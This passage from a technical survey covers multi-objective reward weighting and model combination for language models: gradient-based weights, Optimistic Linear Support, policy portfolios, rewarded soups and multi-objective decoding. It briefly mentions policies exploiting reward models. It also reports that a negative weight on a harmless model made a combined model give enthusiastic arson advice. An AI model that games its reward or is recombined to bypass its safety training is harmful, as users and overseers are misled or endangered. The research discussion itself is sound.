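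The second method of Lu, Wang and colleagues does change the balance between rewards. It computes a gradient $\mathbf{g}_i$ for each objective and updates the weights by

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i \exp\!\big(\tau\, \mathbf{g}_i \cdot \sum_k \mathbf{g}_k\big)}{\sum_j w_j \exp\!\big(\tau\, \mathbf{g}_j \cdot \sum_k \mathbf{g}_k\big)}$$

where τ is a step size. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large or points the same way as the others. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, the weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about 0.2, while the weight on accuracy kept growing. The table compares the method with three fixed weightings. Its figures are averages over the non-dominated checkpoints in each run, and RLOO is another algorithm that compares responses to the same prompt.

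| Algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Fixed | 83.0–83.6% | 831–861 | 0.948–0.960 |
| | Gradient-based | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | Fixed | 75.5–76.4% | 1,336–1,375 | 0.825–0.850 |
| | Gradient-based | 80.2% | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| RLOO | Fixed | 81.5–83.0% | 824–1,100 | 0.905–0.940 |
| | Gradient-based | 82.0% | 701 | 0.980 |

This rule sets the weights without using the designers' preferences. The researchers shrink τ during training so that the weights settle, and the model then trains on the resulting weighted sum. These weights depend on the scale of the rewards, because doubling a reward doubles its gradient.

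Computing a gradient for every objective is also expensive. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, found that it made each training step 159% to 189% longer with two rewards. Their alternative, stage-aware weighting, adds less than 3%. It uses each reward's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ divided by the mean $\mu_k$ over the batch:

$$w_k = \frac{\sigma_k/\mu_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j/\mu_j}$$

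For a reward of 0 or 1 with success rate p, the coefficient is √((1 − p)/p). It is 3 at a success rate of 10%, 1 at 50% and 0.33 at 90%, so an objective's weight falls as the model improves at it. If the model never succeeds, however, the standard deviation and the weight are both zero.

He and colleagues don't state a final objective, but one can work it out approximately when they combine the method with GDPO. GDPO divides each reward by its standard deviation, and the new weight multiplies it by $\sigma_k/\mu_k$. If the spread is similar on every prompt, the standard deviations cancel and leave a weight proportional to $1/\mu_k$. The update then points in the direction

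$$\sum_k \frac{\nabla \mu_k}{\mu_k} = \nabla \log \prod_k \mu_k$$

and training raises the product of the average rewards. This is the product utility under SER from the second section, which in the three-response example favors an even mix of full answers and refusals. Designers who care about individual responses may not want that. The researchers allow for additional fixed weights, which turn the product into one with exponents.

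The measured gains are mostly small. In tool calling, stage-aware weighting raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% with GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 36.3% to 36.4% with GRPO and from 35.6% to 36.6% with GDPO. In summarization, the combined score for quality and conciseness rose from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20 with GRPO. He and colleagues tested only two rewards at a time. They note that adding a constant to a reward changes its coefficient, which is a problem for reward models whose zero point is arbitrary.

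### What to log

A team should record the average of each reward before weighting or normalization, along with the current weights and the average response length. It should also record each reward's covariance with the sum, computed within each prompt's group of responses and then averaged over prompts, because the estimate from one group is too noisy. In the earlier example with weights of 0.5, if the easy reward also has a variance of 0.04, the estimate from eight responses has a standard error of about 0.006, which is more than the covariance of 0.005. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to about 0.0006. The share of prompts with a negative covariance is also useful, since a conflict that affects only some kinds of prompt may not show up in the average.

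The team also needs scores that play no part in training, such as human judgments of a sample of responses or results on a held-out benchmark. Together, these records help to narrow down the cause of a problem:

| What the log shows | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| A reward falls and its covariance is negative | The current weights favor other objectives | Raise its weight or set a threshold, unless the designers accept the trade |
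| A reward falls although its covariance is positive | Updates are too large, or training on some prompts harms others | Use smaller steps and check for a reward with a moving target |
| A reward is flat and its covariance is near zero | The model has mastered the objective, or almost never succeeds at it | Look at the reward's average, and add easier prompts if it is low |
| A reward rises while human or benchmark scores fall | The policy is exploiting the reward model | Stop earlier, cap the reward or retrain the reward model |

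These outside scores have to be frequent enough to catch a short peak. Lu and Jiang tested their models every five steps. With fixed weights, the Qwen2.5 base model averaged 46.5% accuracy on MATH-500 between steps 20 and 40, but ended at about 36% after 315 steps. A checkpoint saved during that early period would have been more accurate than COVER's best final result of 43.5%, though its answers would probably have been longer.

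## Serving many weightings with one model or a few

A company often has to train a model before it knows which reward weights will apply. One customer may want a chatbot that answers medical questions frankly, while another may want one that refuses them, and either could change its mind after launch. Training a new model for each request costs too much, so the company has to decide which models to prepare.

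If every customer's preference is a weighted sum, the company needs a convex coverage set, which is a set of policies that contains a policy with the highest weighted sum for every choice of non-negative weights. This set can be much smaller than the Pareto front. Two of the ten routes are enough in Deep Sea Treasure, and without a KL penalty the three-response example needs only a policy that always gives response a and one that always gives response b. If customers accept random mixes, mixing the policies in a convex coverage set also reaches every Pareto-optimal average.

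### Optimistic Linear Support

Training on evenly spaced weights wastes runs, because many weightings lead to the same policy. Optimistic Linear Support, which *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes, uses the results so far to choose the next weighting:

1. Train one policy for each objective alone. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) gives such starting weights infinite priority so that they run first.
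2. For every weighting, find the highest weighted sum among the policies trained so far. With two objectives, the plot of this sum against the weight is a chain of straight segments. The segments meet at corner weights, where two policies tie.
3. At each corner weight, calculate the most that any undiscovered policy could score, and subtract the current best score.
4. Train at the corner weight where this gap is largest.
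5. If the new policy beats the current best score, add it to the set, delete the corner weights it makes obsolete and calculate the new ones. Otherwise, mark the corner weight as finished.
6. Stop when every corner weight is finished or every gap is small enough to ignore.

Suppose the first two runs produce value vectors of (10, 0) and (0, 10). With a weight of w on the first objective, these policies score 10w and 10(1 − w), so they tie at weights of (0.5, 0.5) with a score of 5. The next run uses those weights and produces a policy with values (7, 7), which scores 7. The new policy ties with (10, 0) when 10w = 7 and with (0, 10) when 10(1 − w) = 7, so the next weightings to try are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). If neither run scores above 7, the set is complete after five runs.

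Each policy's score is a straight line in w, so the highest score over all policies is a convex function of w. Between any two of its points, a convex function never rises above the straight line joining them, which gives the upper limit in step 3. The best scores are 7 at w = 0.5 and 10 at w = 1, so no policy can score more than 8.2 at w = 0.7, which is 1.2 more than the current 7.

The same geometry explains why the algorithm needs to check only corner weights. Between two corners, the current best score is a straight line and the best possible score is convex, so the gap between the two scores is largest at one of the corners. *Demonstration Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits the general theorem to Diederik Roijers.

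*Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) proves that a related algorithm finishes after finitely many runs if each run returns an optimal policy. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee an optimal policy. If the run at equal weights had stopped at (6, 6), the calculated limit at w = 0.7 would have been 7.6 instead of 8.2, and the algorithm might have skipped a weighting worth trying. With a KL penalty, every change in the weights also changes the best policy slightly, so no finite set of policies contains the best one for every weighting, and the team has to stop at a chosen tolerance.

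### Measuring a set of policies

Researchers usually compare sets of policies by hypervolume, the size of the region that a set dominates, and by expected utility, the best weighted sum in the set averaged over randomly drawn weights. The table gives both measures for the policies from the example, with hypervolume measured from each of two reference points and w drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

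| Set of policies | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Hypervolume from (−1, −1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 7) | 49 | 64 | 7.0 |
| (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 0 | 21 | 7.5 |
| All three | 49 | 70 | 7.9 |

The single compromise has a higher hypervolume than the two extremes but a lower expected utility. Adding the extremes to the compromise does not increase the hypervolume measured from (0, 0), although the extremes serve users with strong preferences much better. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) notes that a varied set of poor policies can also have a high hypervolume despite a low average score across weightings.

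Expected utility depends on the assumed distribution of weights and on the scale of each reward. If most users want a near-equal balance, (7, 7) serves them better than the extremes, regardless of the average under uniform weights. The average can also be high when some users are served poorly. With only the two extremes available, a user with equal weights gets 5 instead of 7. A team should therefore also report the largest loss at any weighting.

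### Spacing the results instead of the weights

A company may want to show customers a range of distinct behaviors, but evenly spaced weights rarely produce such a range. In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) measure how fast the value vector moves along the Pareto front as the weight changes. For single responses with a KL penalty, they find that this speed is proportional to the variance of the difference between the two rewards under the current policy, divided by β, up to a factor between 0.71 and 1. In the three-response example with β = 0.1, this variance is 0.84 at equal weights, where the model mixes a and b. It falls to 0.03 at a helpfulness weight of 0.8, where the model nearly always gives a.

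The next table compares five evenly spaced weights with five weights that space the average rewards evenly along the front.

| Even weights on helpfulness | Average helpfulness | Adjusted weights on helpfulness | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.435 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.565 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

The even weights produce only three clearly different models. SURF finds better weights without knowing the front beforehand. It starts with even weights, trains each model briefly and measures the distances between neighboring value vectors. It then moves the weights towards values that would equalize these distances, and continues training from the existing models. The researchers prove that, under smoothness conditions, the remaining error in the estimated map from weights to positions on the front shrinks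 with the square of the number of models.

They tested SURF on a model with half a billion parameters that summarizes Reddit posts, using rewards for quality and factual faithfulness. With the same training budget, hypervolume was 4.03 with SURF and 3.76 with even weights. The longest gap between neighboring models was 2.9 times the shortest with SURF and 5.9 times with even weights, though SURF's ratio had a standard deviation of 5.4 across batches of 64 prompts.

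Evenly spaced solutions don't necessarily serve users well. The distances depend on the units of the rewards, so doubling one reward changes which weights look evenly spaced. Among the methods tested on Deep Sea Treasure, rewarded soups, which average the parameters of separately trained models, gave the most evenly spaced solutions, but those solutions fell short of the front. SURF's theory and main experiments also cover only two objectives.

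### A small portfolio with a guarantee

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, limit the loss at every weighting instead of spreading the models evenly. Write $J_{\mathbf{w}}(\pi)$ for a policy's weighted sum minus any KL penalty, and $\mathrm{opt}_{\mathbf{w}}$ for the best achievable value. A portfolio meets tolerances ε and δ if, for every set of weights that add up to 1, it contains a policy with

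$$J_{\mathbf{w}}(\pi) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{opt}_{\mathbf{w}} - \delta$$

The three policies from the earlier example already form such a portfolio. Their weakest points are w = 0.7 and w = 0.3, where they score 7 and no policy can score more than 8.2. They are within 15% of the best possible score at every weighting, so the team can stop there if 15% is acceptable.

The algorithm, called PALM, begins with a grid of weightings fine enough to represent all the others. The grid gets denser as a weight approaches zero, because the difference between 0.05 and 0.1 is larger in relative terms than that between 0.5 and 0.55. PALM then uses limits like the 8.2 above to check whether an existing model is good enough for a weighting, and trains a new one only where it can't show this. Finally, it removes models that the others make redundant.

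For d rewards, the portfolio contains at most

$$d\,\Big(2 + \frac{6}{\mu}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big)^{d-1}$$

models, where μ and α control the tolerances. For two rewards, a μ of 0.1 and an α of 0.01, this allows 556 models for a relative loss of up to 20% plus an additive loss. The experiments needed far fewer:

| Task | Rewards | Weightings in the grid | Policies computed | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
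| Math problems | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| General assistance | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

In the safety and general assistance tasks, each "policy" was a setting for combining models during text generation, so a new one required no training. PALM's portfolios generally had smaller worst-case losses than equally large ones built from evenly spaced or random weights. The comparison favors PALM somewhat, because it computed more policies than it kept, while the alternatives used every policy they computed. But when the researchers replaced only PALM's grid with an evenly spaced one, results generally got worse with a similar amount of computation.

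On one safety prompt, about whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, weights of 0.5 each gave almost the same response as an extreme weighting. PALM instead selected weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, which gave a clearly different response.

The guarantee assumes that training finds the best policy for each weighting. Kim and colleagues show that if training falls short, the shortfall adds to the tolerance. In practice they measure losses against what the same training method achieves, so a portfolio can meet its target even if every model in it is poor.

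### One policy that takes the weights as an input

A single network can also serve every weighting if it receives the weights as an extra input. Training draws new weights for each episode, gives them to the policy and rewards it with the matching weighted sum. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan introduced an influential version, envelope Q-learning, in 2019. For each state, action and set of weights, a network estimates the value vector **Q**. After a step with reward vector **r** that leads to state s′, training moves the estimate towards

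$$\mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*, \mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a,\,\mathbf{w}'}\; \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s', a, \mathbf{w}')$$

The maximum is taken over other weightings as well as actions, so the update for one weighting can use what the network has learned for another. Suppose the current weights are (0.7, 0.3), and the network's best estimate for those weights is (6, 6), which scores 6. If the network has already learned a policy with value (8, 3) for different weights, that policy scores 6.5 under the current ones, so the update uses it.

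Language-model versions also pair each training prompt with randomly drawn weights, but the model may learn to ignore them. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model to navigate mazes, with the weights as an input and rewards for reaching the exit, collecting gold, collecting diamonds and avoiding lava. The best of three answers scored 0.205 on average, whether the model received the target weights or random ones. The best of six also scored 0.205, because the model had learned to give only one answer per maze.

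A likely cause is that some responses are fairly good under most weightings, so the model learns those first. Once it always gives the same response, every GRPO advantage is zero and it can't learn to use the weights from further training. But this run failed in other ways too. Ordinary GRPO scored 0.432 and the untrained model 0.341, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well a successful run would follow its weights.

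*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) presents D3PO, which makes two changes to PPO to prevent such collapse. First, it calculates an advantage for each objective, applies PPO's clipping rule to each one, and only then multiplies by the weights. Suppose an action has advantages of +3 and −1, the weights are 0.5 each, and clipping starts when the action's probability has risen by 20%. Before clipping starts, both orders give the same total of +1, if the advantages are scaled in the same way. After that, ordinary PPO stops raising the probability, but D3PO clips only the positive advantage, so the negative one lowers the probability again. The researchers argue that weighting first loses information because opposing advantages cancel. In this example, however, they still cancel under D3PO until clipping starts. D3PO also normalizes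 each objective separately, which can change the effective weights.

The second change compares the policy's behavior under two nearby weightings, **w** and **w**′, and adds the penalty

$$\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathbf{w}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathbf{w}'}) - \alpha\,\lVert \mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}'\rVert_1\big)^2$$

where α sets how much behavior should differ for a given difference in weights. A policy that ignores its weights incurs this penalty everywhere. The drawback is that the best policy sometimes should stay the same. In the three-response example without a KL penalty, a is best at every helpfulness weight above 0.5, but the penalty still pushes the policy to vary.

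On six simulated control tasks, D3PO had the highest hypervolume and expected utility of the six methods compared. Its expected utility was higher than the next best method's by 2% on a task with nine objectives and by up to 84% on a two-objective task with a four-legged robot. Ambadkar and colleagues gave every method the same number of steps in the environment, after finding that two earlier papers hadn't counted the steps of parallel processes. When they removed either of D3PO's two changes, the policy for a humanoid robot collapsed to a single trade-off.

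Hypervolume and expected utility can miss a policy that responds wrongly to the weights it is given, because both measure the set of outcomes without checking which weights produced which outcome. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds an ordering score, which measures how consistently an objective's result rises with its weight. On a task with 100 types of resource and 100 demands, a graph-based network had about four times the hypervolume of a plain network (14.2 million against 3.6 million) but a lower ordering score (0.67 against 0.86).

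A more direct test is to run the policy with many sets of weights as input and score every result under each set. If entering (0.6, 0.4) gives a higher score under the weights (0.7, 0.3) than entering (0.7, 0.3) does, the policy is responding incorrectly to its input.

### Several answers for different weightings

Vector Policy Optimization, the method mentioned earlier in which Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues train a model to write several answers at once, needs no weights as input. The model writes each answer with the previous ones in view, and the whole set S earns

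$$R(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\Big[\max_{y \in S}\; \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(y)\Big]$$

where the weights are drawn at random. In the three-response example, two copies of a earn 0.5 on average, but a set with a and b earns 0.75, so the model has a reason to offer both. Random weights alone would not have this effect. The average of **w** · **r** for a single answer is just its score under the average weights, so training one answer at a time on random weights is the same, on average, as training on fixed ones.

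The researchers mainly use the method to improve search under a fixed, known weighting. The system samples 30 answers and keeps the one with the highest weighted reward:

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with random weights | Trained for best of k | Vector Policy Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several documents | 0.423 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.802 | 0.832 |
| Mazes | 0.714 | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.577 | 0.593 |
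| Chained logic puzzles | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.237 | 0.279 |
| Tool calls | 0.123 | 0.925 | 0.907 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

The "best of k" method, which directly rewards the best answer in a group under fixed weights, comes close to Vector Policy Optimization on two of the tasks. In the mazes, the untrained model beats every trained one when it gets 30 tries, so training mainly reduced the number of tries needed.

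The more relevant test for users with different weights averages the score of the best of three answers over random weightings. On the document questions, Vector Policy Optimization scored 0.856 on this test, GRPO scored 0.830, and GRPO with three times as many training samples scored 0.841.

Vector Policy Optimization gives up some quality in single answers. On competitive programming problems, the model trained with GRPO did better when each model had one attempt. Both models failed a set of 32 problems with 30 attempts each. When an evolutionary search repeatedly revised candidate programs for these problems, the model trained with Vector Policy Optimization kept solving more of them, while the GRPO model soon stopped improving. Vector Policy Optimization helps little when the same answer scores best on all the rewards. On general chat data with five such rewards, its best answers scored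 no higher than those of the ordinary methods.

### Choosing among outputs afterwards

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, asks when developers should leave the weighting out of training. One theorem covers a model trained on one weighting and used under another that favors a different response. If the KL penalty is weak enough, this model scores lower than a system that learns the user's weights and then picks the best response the original model could have given. Gans calls the loss a capability tax.

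To see the size of the effect, suppose a user in the three-response example wants weights of 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on safety. The system either gives one response or samples eight and picks the best under those weights. Trained models use a β of 0.1 and a uniform reference model.

| Model | One response | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, untrained | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Trained on the opposite weights (0.7, 0.3) | 0.31 | 0.38 |
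| Trained on the user's weights (0.3, 0.7) | 0.68 | 0.70 |

Selection can't make up for training on the opposite weights, because the resulting model refuses less than 2% of the time and eight samples rarely include a refusal. With selection, the untrained model does about as well as a model trained for this user, and it can also serve users with different weights. But it needs eight times as many samples, and the system has to score each one.

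Gans's theorem doesn't account for this, since it assumes a selector that always finds the best response. Gans accepts that training is better when time or computing power allows only a few samples, and proves that it also helps when the objective is stable and the reward measures it correctly. If developers must train on one weighting but expect others, Gans recommends a stronger KL penalty, which keeps more alternatives available.

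The case for waiting is stronger for the classifiers that decide whether to show a response. Developers can train such a classifier, without weighting its errors, to estimate the probability that a response is acceptable. If showing a bad response is nine times as harmful as blocking a good one, the system should show only responses with a probability above 0.9. If the ratio later falls to four, the developers can lower the threshold to 0.8 without retraining. But people who have to act on the probabilities themselves may ignore or misread them, and Gans shows that building the weighting into the classifier can then work better.

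For text generation, the deciding factor is how often the original model produces what each user wants. If one in 1,000 of its outputs is suitable, eight samples have less than a 1% chance of including a suitable one, and a team would need about 2,300 samples for a 90% chance.

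## Combining separately trained models by averaging

A company can also train one model for each reward, then average the finished models in whatever proportions a user wants. With three rewards, this takes three training runs, no matter how many different weightings users want.

### Rewarded soups

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, combine the models by averaging their parameters. Their method has three steps:

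1. Take one pretrained model and train a separate copy of it on each reward. With N rewards, this gives N sets of parameters, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$.
2. Once the user's preference is known, compute averages $\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i$ for several choices of non-negative coefficients that add up to 1. Score each merged model on validation prompts and keep the one that suits the preference best.
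3. Use that merged model to answer users. It costs no more to run than one of the originals.

The method depends on two working hypotheses. The first is that, on every reward, a merged model scores at least as high as the matching average of the separate models' scores:

$$V_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i V_k(\theta_i)$$

Here $V_k$ is the average of reward k. The right-hand side is the average reward from sending each request to one of the separate models at random, with probabilities $\lambda_i$, so the hypothesis means that merging is never worse than random routing. The second hypothesis is that the merged models cover the whole Pareto front, so that some choice of coefficients reaches each Pareto-optimal value vector. Nobody knows the true front for a large model, so Rame and colleagues compare the merged models with models retrained on weighted sums of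 the rewards.

They tested the method on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using one reward for the completeness of a summary and one for its factual accuracy. The merged models scored above the straight line between the two originals, as the first hypothesis requires. To compare whole fronts, the researchers used a reversed form of hypervolume, the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better:

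| Texts to summarize | Merging two models | Retraining at each weighting |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

With only two training runs, merging was 8% worse than retraining on news and 1% better on Reddit posts. In image captioning, the two methods tied at 0.140 on one pair of rewards. Merging compared best with retraining when the rewards were similar. It did worse than retraining when one reward was METEOR, a measure of caption quality, because optimizing for METEOR lowered the other scores. Rame and colleagues expect less favorable results when rewards are directly opposed.

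### The exact answer under a KL penalty

If every model is trained with a KL penalty, there is a formula for the policy that retraining would ideally produce. Suppose each model i maximizes its own reward $r_i$, with the same reference model and the same β. By the earlier formula, its best policy $\pi_i(y)$ is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r_i(y)/\beta}$ divided by a constant $Z_i$. Now raise each policy to the power of its reward weight and multiply the results. If the weights add up to 1, the reference model appears exactly once:

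$$\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(y)/\beta}}{\prod_i Z_i^{w_i}}$$

The denominator is the same for every response, so the right-hand side is proportional to the best policy for the weighted reward. Rescaling the products so that they add up to 1 gives that policy.

For example, suppose a response is a single token with two options. One model gives them probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) and the other (0.3, 0.7). With equal weights, the products are √(0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.49 and √(0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.37, which rescale to about (0.57, 0.43). An ordinary average would give (0.55, 0.45). The two methods differ more when one model gives an option a probability near zero. Combining (0.999, 0.001) with (0.5, 0.5) gives the second option about 25% under an ordinary average but only about 3% under the product.

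The common β matters because each model's β affects how much weight its reward receives in the combination. If the helpfulness model was trained with a β of 0.05 and the safety model with 0.1, combining them with equal exponents would give helpfulness twice the weight of safety. To correct this, a team can multiply each exponent by that model's β and divide by the β chosen for the combined model. If the exponents no longer add up to 1, the remainder becomes the reference model's exponent.

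The KL penalty is also essential. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, prove that without a suitable penalty, no method that uses only the finished models can guarantee a good combination. In the three-response example without the penalty, a model trained only on helpfulness would always give a, and one trained only on safety would always give b. If the partial answer c scored (0.6, 0.6) instead of (0.4, 0.4), it would be the best response at equal weights. But the two finished models would be the same in either case, so no method could tell from them alone whether c was the best response.

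With the penalty, that information survives in very small probabilities. For a uniform reference model and a β of 0.1, the helpfulness model's probabilities are 99.7% for a, 0.25% for c and about 0.0045% for b. The safety model has the same probabilities with a and b swapped. Multiplying the two models' probabilities at equal weights gives shares of 42% for a, 42% for b and 16% for c, exactly as retraining would.

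This makes the result sensitive to errors in probabilities that training hardly tests. The helpfulness model almost never produces b, so training might leave its probability at 0.01% instead of 0.0045%. The combined policy would then give b 52% of the time and a only 35%. Shi and colleagues prove that the loss, measured in units of β, is at most

$$2\,e^{C}\,\mathcal{L}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the largest error in any log-probability and C is an upper limit on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_i)$. They expect C to be small in practice. In this example it is about 4.2, which makes the multiplier about 140, so the guarantee is of little use once the models have moved far from the reference.

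### Mixing models one token at a time

No one can list every possible response to a prompt, so Shi and colleagues' method, multi-objective decoding, applies the product formula one token at a time. Each model computes log-probabilities for the next token from the prompt and the text so far. The method multiplies these by the model's weight, adds the results for each token across models, and picks the token with the highest total.

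This only approximates the formula for whole responses. Suppose every response has two tokens, and both models choose X or Y as the first token with equal probability. After X, both always choose the same second token. After Y, one model chooses P 90% of the time and Q 10%, and the other does the reverse. For whole responses, the product is 0.5 for the response starting with X and 0.15 for each of the two starting with Y, so the exact policy starts with X 62.5% of the time. Mixing and rescaling the first token alone gives X only 50%, because that calculation leaves out the models' disagreement after Y. Correcting it would require adding up the products for every possible continuation.

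Always picking the highest-scoring token adds a second difference from the exact policy, because it makes the system deterministic. If the three example responses were single tokens, then with weights of 0.52 on helpfulness and 0.48 on safety, the system would produce response a every time and score 0 on safety. The exact policy averages 0.40 on safety under those weights.

Even so, the method often beats parameter averaging. Shi and colleagues trained three copies of Llama 2, each with 7 billion parameters, for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, and combined them at ten weightings. The table gives the weighted reward at five of these:

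| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness, humor) | Multi-objective decoding | Averaged parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 |

The paper's headline gain of 12.8% comes from the second row. That percentage means little, because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. If every reward were one point higher, the same difference of 0.05 would be a gain of 3.6%. Parameter averaging did better at the last three of the ten weightings in the table. In a separate comparison on two rewards, retraining beat multi-objective decoding at balancing harmlessness with humor.

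The method also takes more memory and compute to run, because all the models have to be in memory and each has to process every token. They need less memory if they are adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to a shared base model.

In return, the models can differ in size and design, provided they divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter assistants, which can't be combined by parameter averaging. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the mixture scored 45.1% on a coding test and 44% on grade-school math, compared with 41.7% and 33% for the coding model alone. With equal weights, it scored 22.0% on coding, worse than any of the three models alone.

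Negative weights also work, which makes the method easy to misuse. When the researchers put a weight of 5 on a helpful model and −4 on a harmless one, the combination gave enthusiastic advice on arson. Anyone who can run both models can do this without training them further.

### Why averaging parameters works without a guarantee

Averaging parameters is different from applying the product formula, which combines probabilities. Shi and colleagues prove that there may be no coefficients for which the averaged parameters give the best policy. Their counterexample has three responses and three rewards, and each reward is 1 for one response and 0 for the other two. The reference model is uniform and β is 1.

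The network has two layers, and the score it gives response i is the product of a parameter in the first layer and one in the second. Merging multiplies both by $\lambda_i$, so the three scores are

$$\lambda_1^2, \quad \lambda_2^2, \quad \lambda_3^2$$

The network then converts these scores to probabilities proportional to their exponentials. For reward weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the best policy needs scores of t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3 for some number t. Since the scores are squares, t can't be negative. The coefficients would have to be the square roots of these scores, so they would add up to at least √(1/3) + √(2/3), or about 1.39. But the coefficients have to add up to 1, so no merged model is optimal.

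The loss in this example is small, though. Using the reward weights as coefficients still achieves 87% of the possible improvement over the reference model, after subtracting the KL penalty.

Merging works much better if training changes the parameters only slightly. Over a small enough range, any smooth network is close to linear in its parameters. If z stands for the scores from which the network computes its token probabilities, then

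$$z\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \approx \sum_i \lambda_i\, z(\theta_i)$$

Averaging the models' token scores (logits) and converting the result to probabilities is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the models' token probabilities and rescaling to sum to one. Averaging the models' parameters approximates this token-by-token mixture but requires running only one model. The two methods are identical if training changes only a final linear layer.

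The error grows with the square of the distance between the models. Take a score that is the product of two parameters, u and v, both of which start at 1. If one model raises u to 1.1 and another raises v to 1.1, each has a score of 1.1, and the merged model has 1.05², or 1.1025. The error is 0.0025. If the models raise u and v to 2 instead, the merged score is 2.25 rather than 2, so a change ten times as large makes the error a hundred times as large. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a general bound of this kind for two trained models:

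$$\text{loss}\Big(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\Big) - \frac{\text{loss}(\theta_1) + \text{loss}(\theta_2)}{2} \;\le\; \frac{L}{8}\,\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_2 \rVert^2$$

where L limits how sharply the loss can curve. Models trained from the same start tend to stay close together, which keeps the right-hand side small.

Starting from the same model also keeps the networks' internal units matched. Shuffling the units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what a network does, so two networks trained from different random starts may use the same position for unrelated purposes. Averaging them then combines unrelated parameters. Song and Zheng explain that copies of one pretrained model avoid this because training largely preserves each unit's role.

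Differences in sign can cause the same problem. In the example with u and v, the parameters (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the same score, but their average gives a score of zero. Shi and colleagues showed this with two real models, trained for relevance and factual accuracy. In each of the last two layers of one model, they reversed the signs of two sets of parameters. The reversals cancel out, so the model's behavior stayed the same. Parameter averaging had been about as good as multi-objective decoding before the change and was clearly worse after it.

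### Bone Soups

A merged model depends on the separate models as well as on the coefficients. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show with a small example that training each model on a single reward may not be the best preparation for merging. The "model" has two parameters, x and y, and the rewards are

$$
\begin{aligned}
r_1 &= -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2 \\
r_2 &= -(x-3)^2 - 4(y+1)^2
\end{aligned}
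$$

The first reward is highest at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). For a user who weights them equally, the best point is (2, −0.6), because the second reward is four times as sensitive to y. Averaging the two models equally gives (2, 0). The alternative is to train one model on 0.6 of the first reward and 0.4 of the second, and another on the reverse. These models are closer together, and their average almost reaches the best point:

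| Method | Parameters | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average of single-reward models, equal coefficients | (2, 0) | −3.50 |
| Average of single-reward models, best coefficients | (2.43, −0.43) | −2.86 |
| Average of models trained on mixed rewards | (2, −0.58) | −2.60 |
| Best possible | (2, −0.6) | −2.60 |

The second row isn't in the paper, but it belongs in the comparison because rewarded soups, as first proposed, lets a team choose the coefficients on validation data. Doing so here recovers about 70% of the loss. The rest remains because no single coefficient is right for both x and y.

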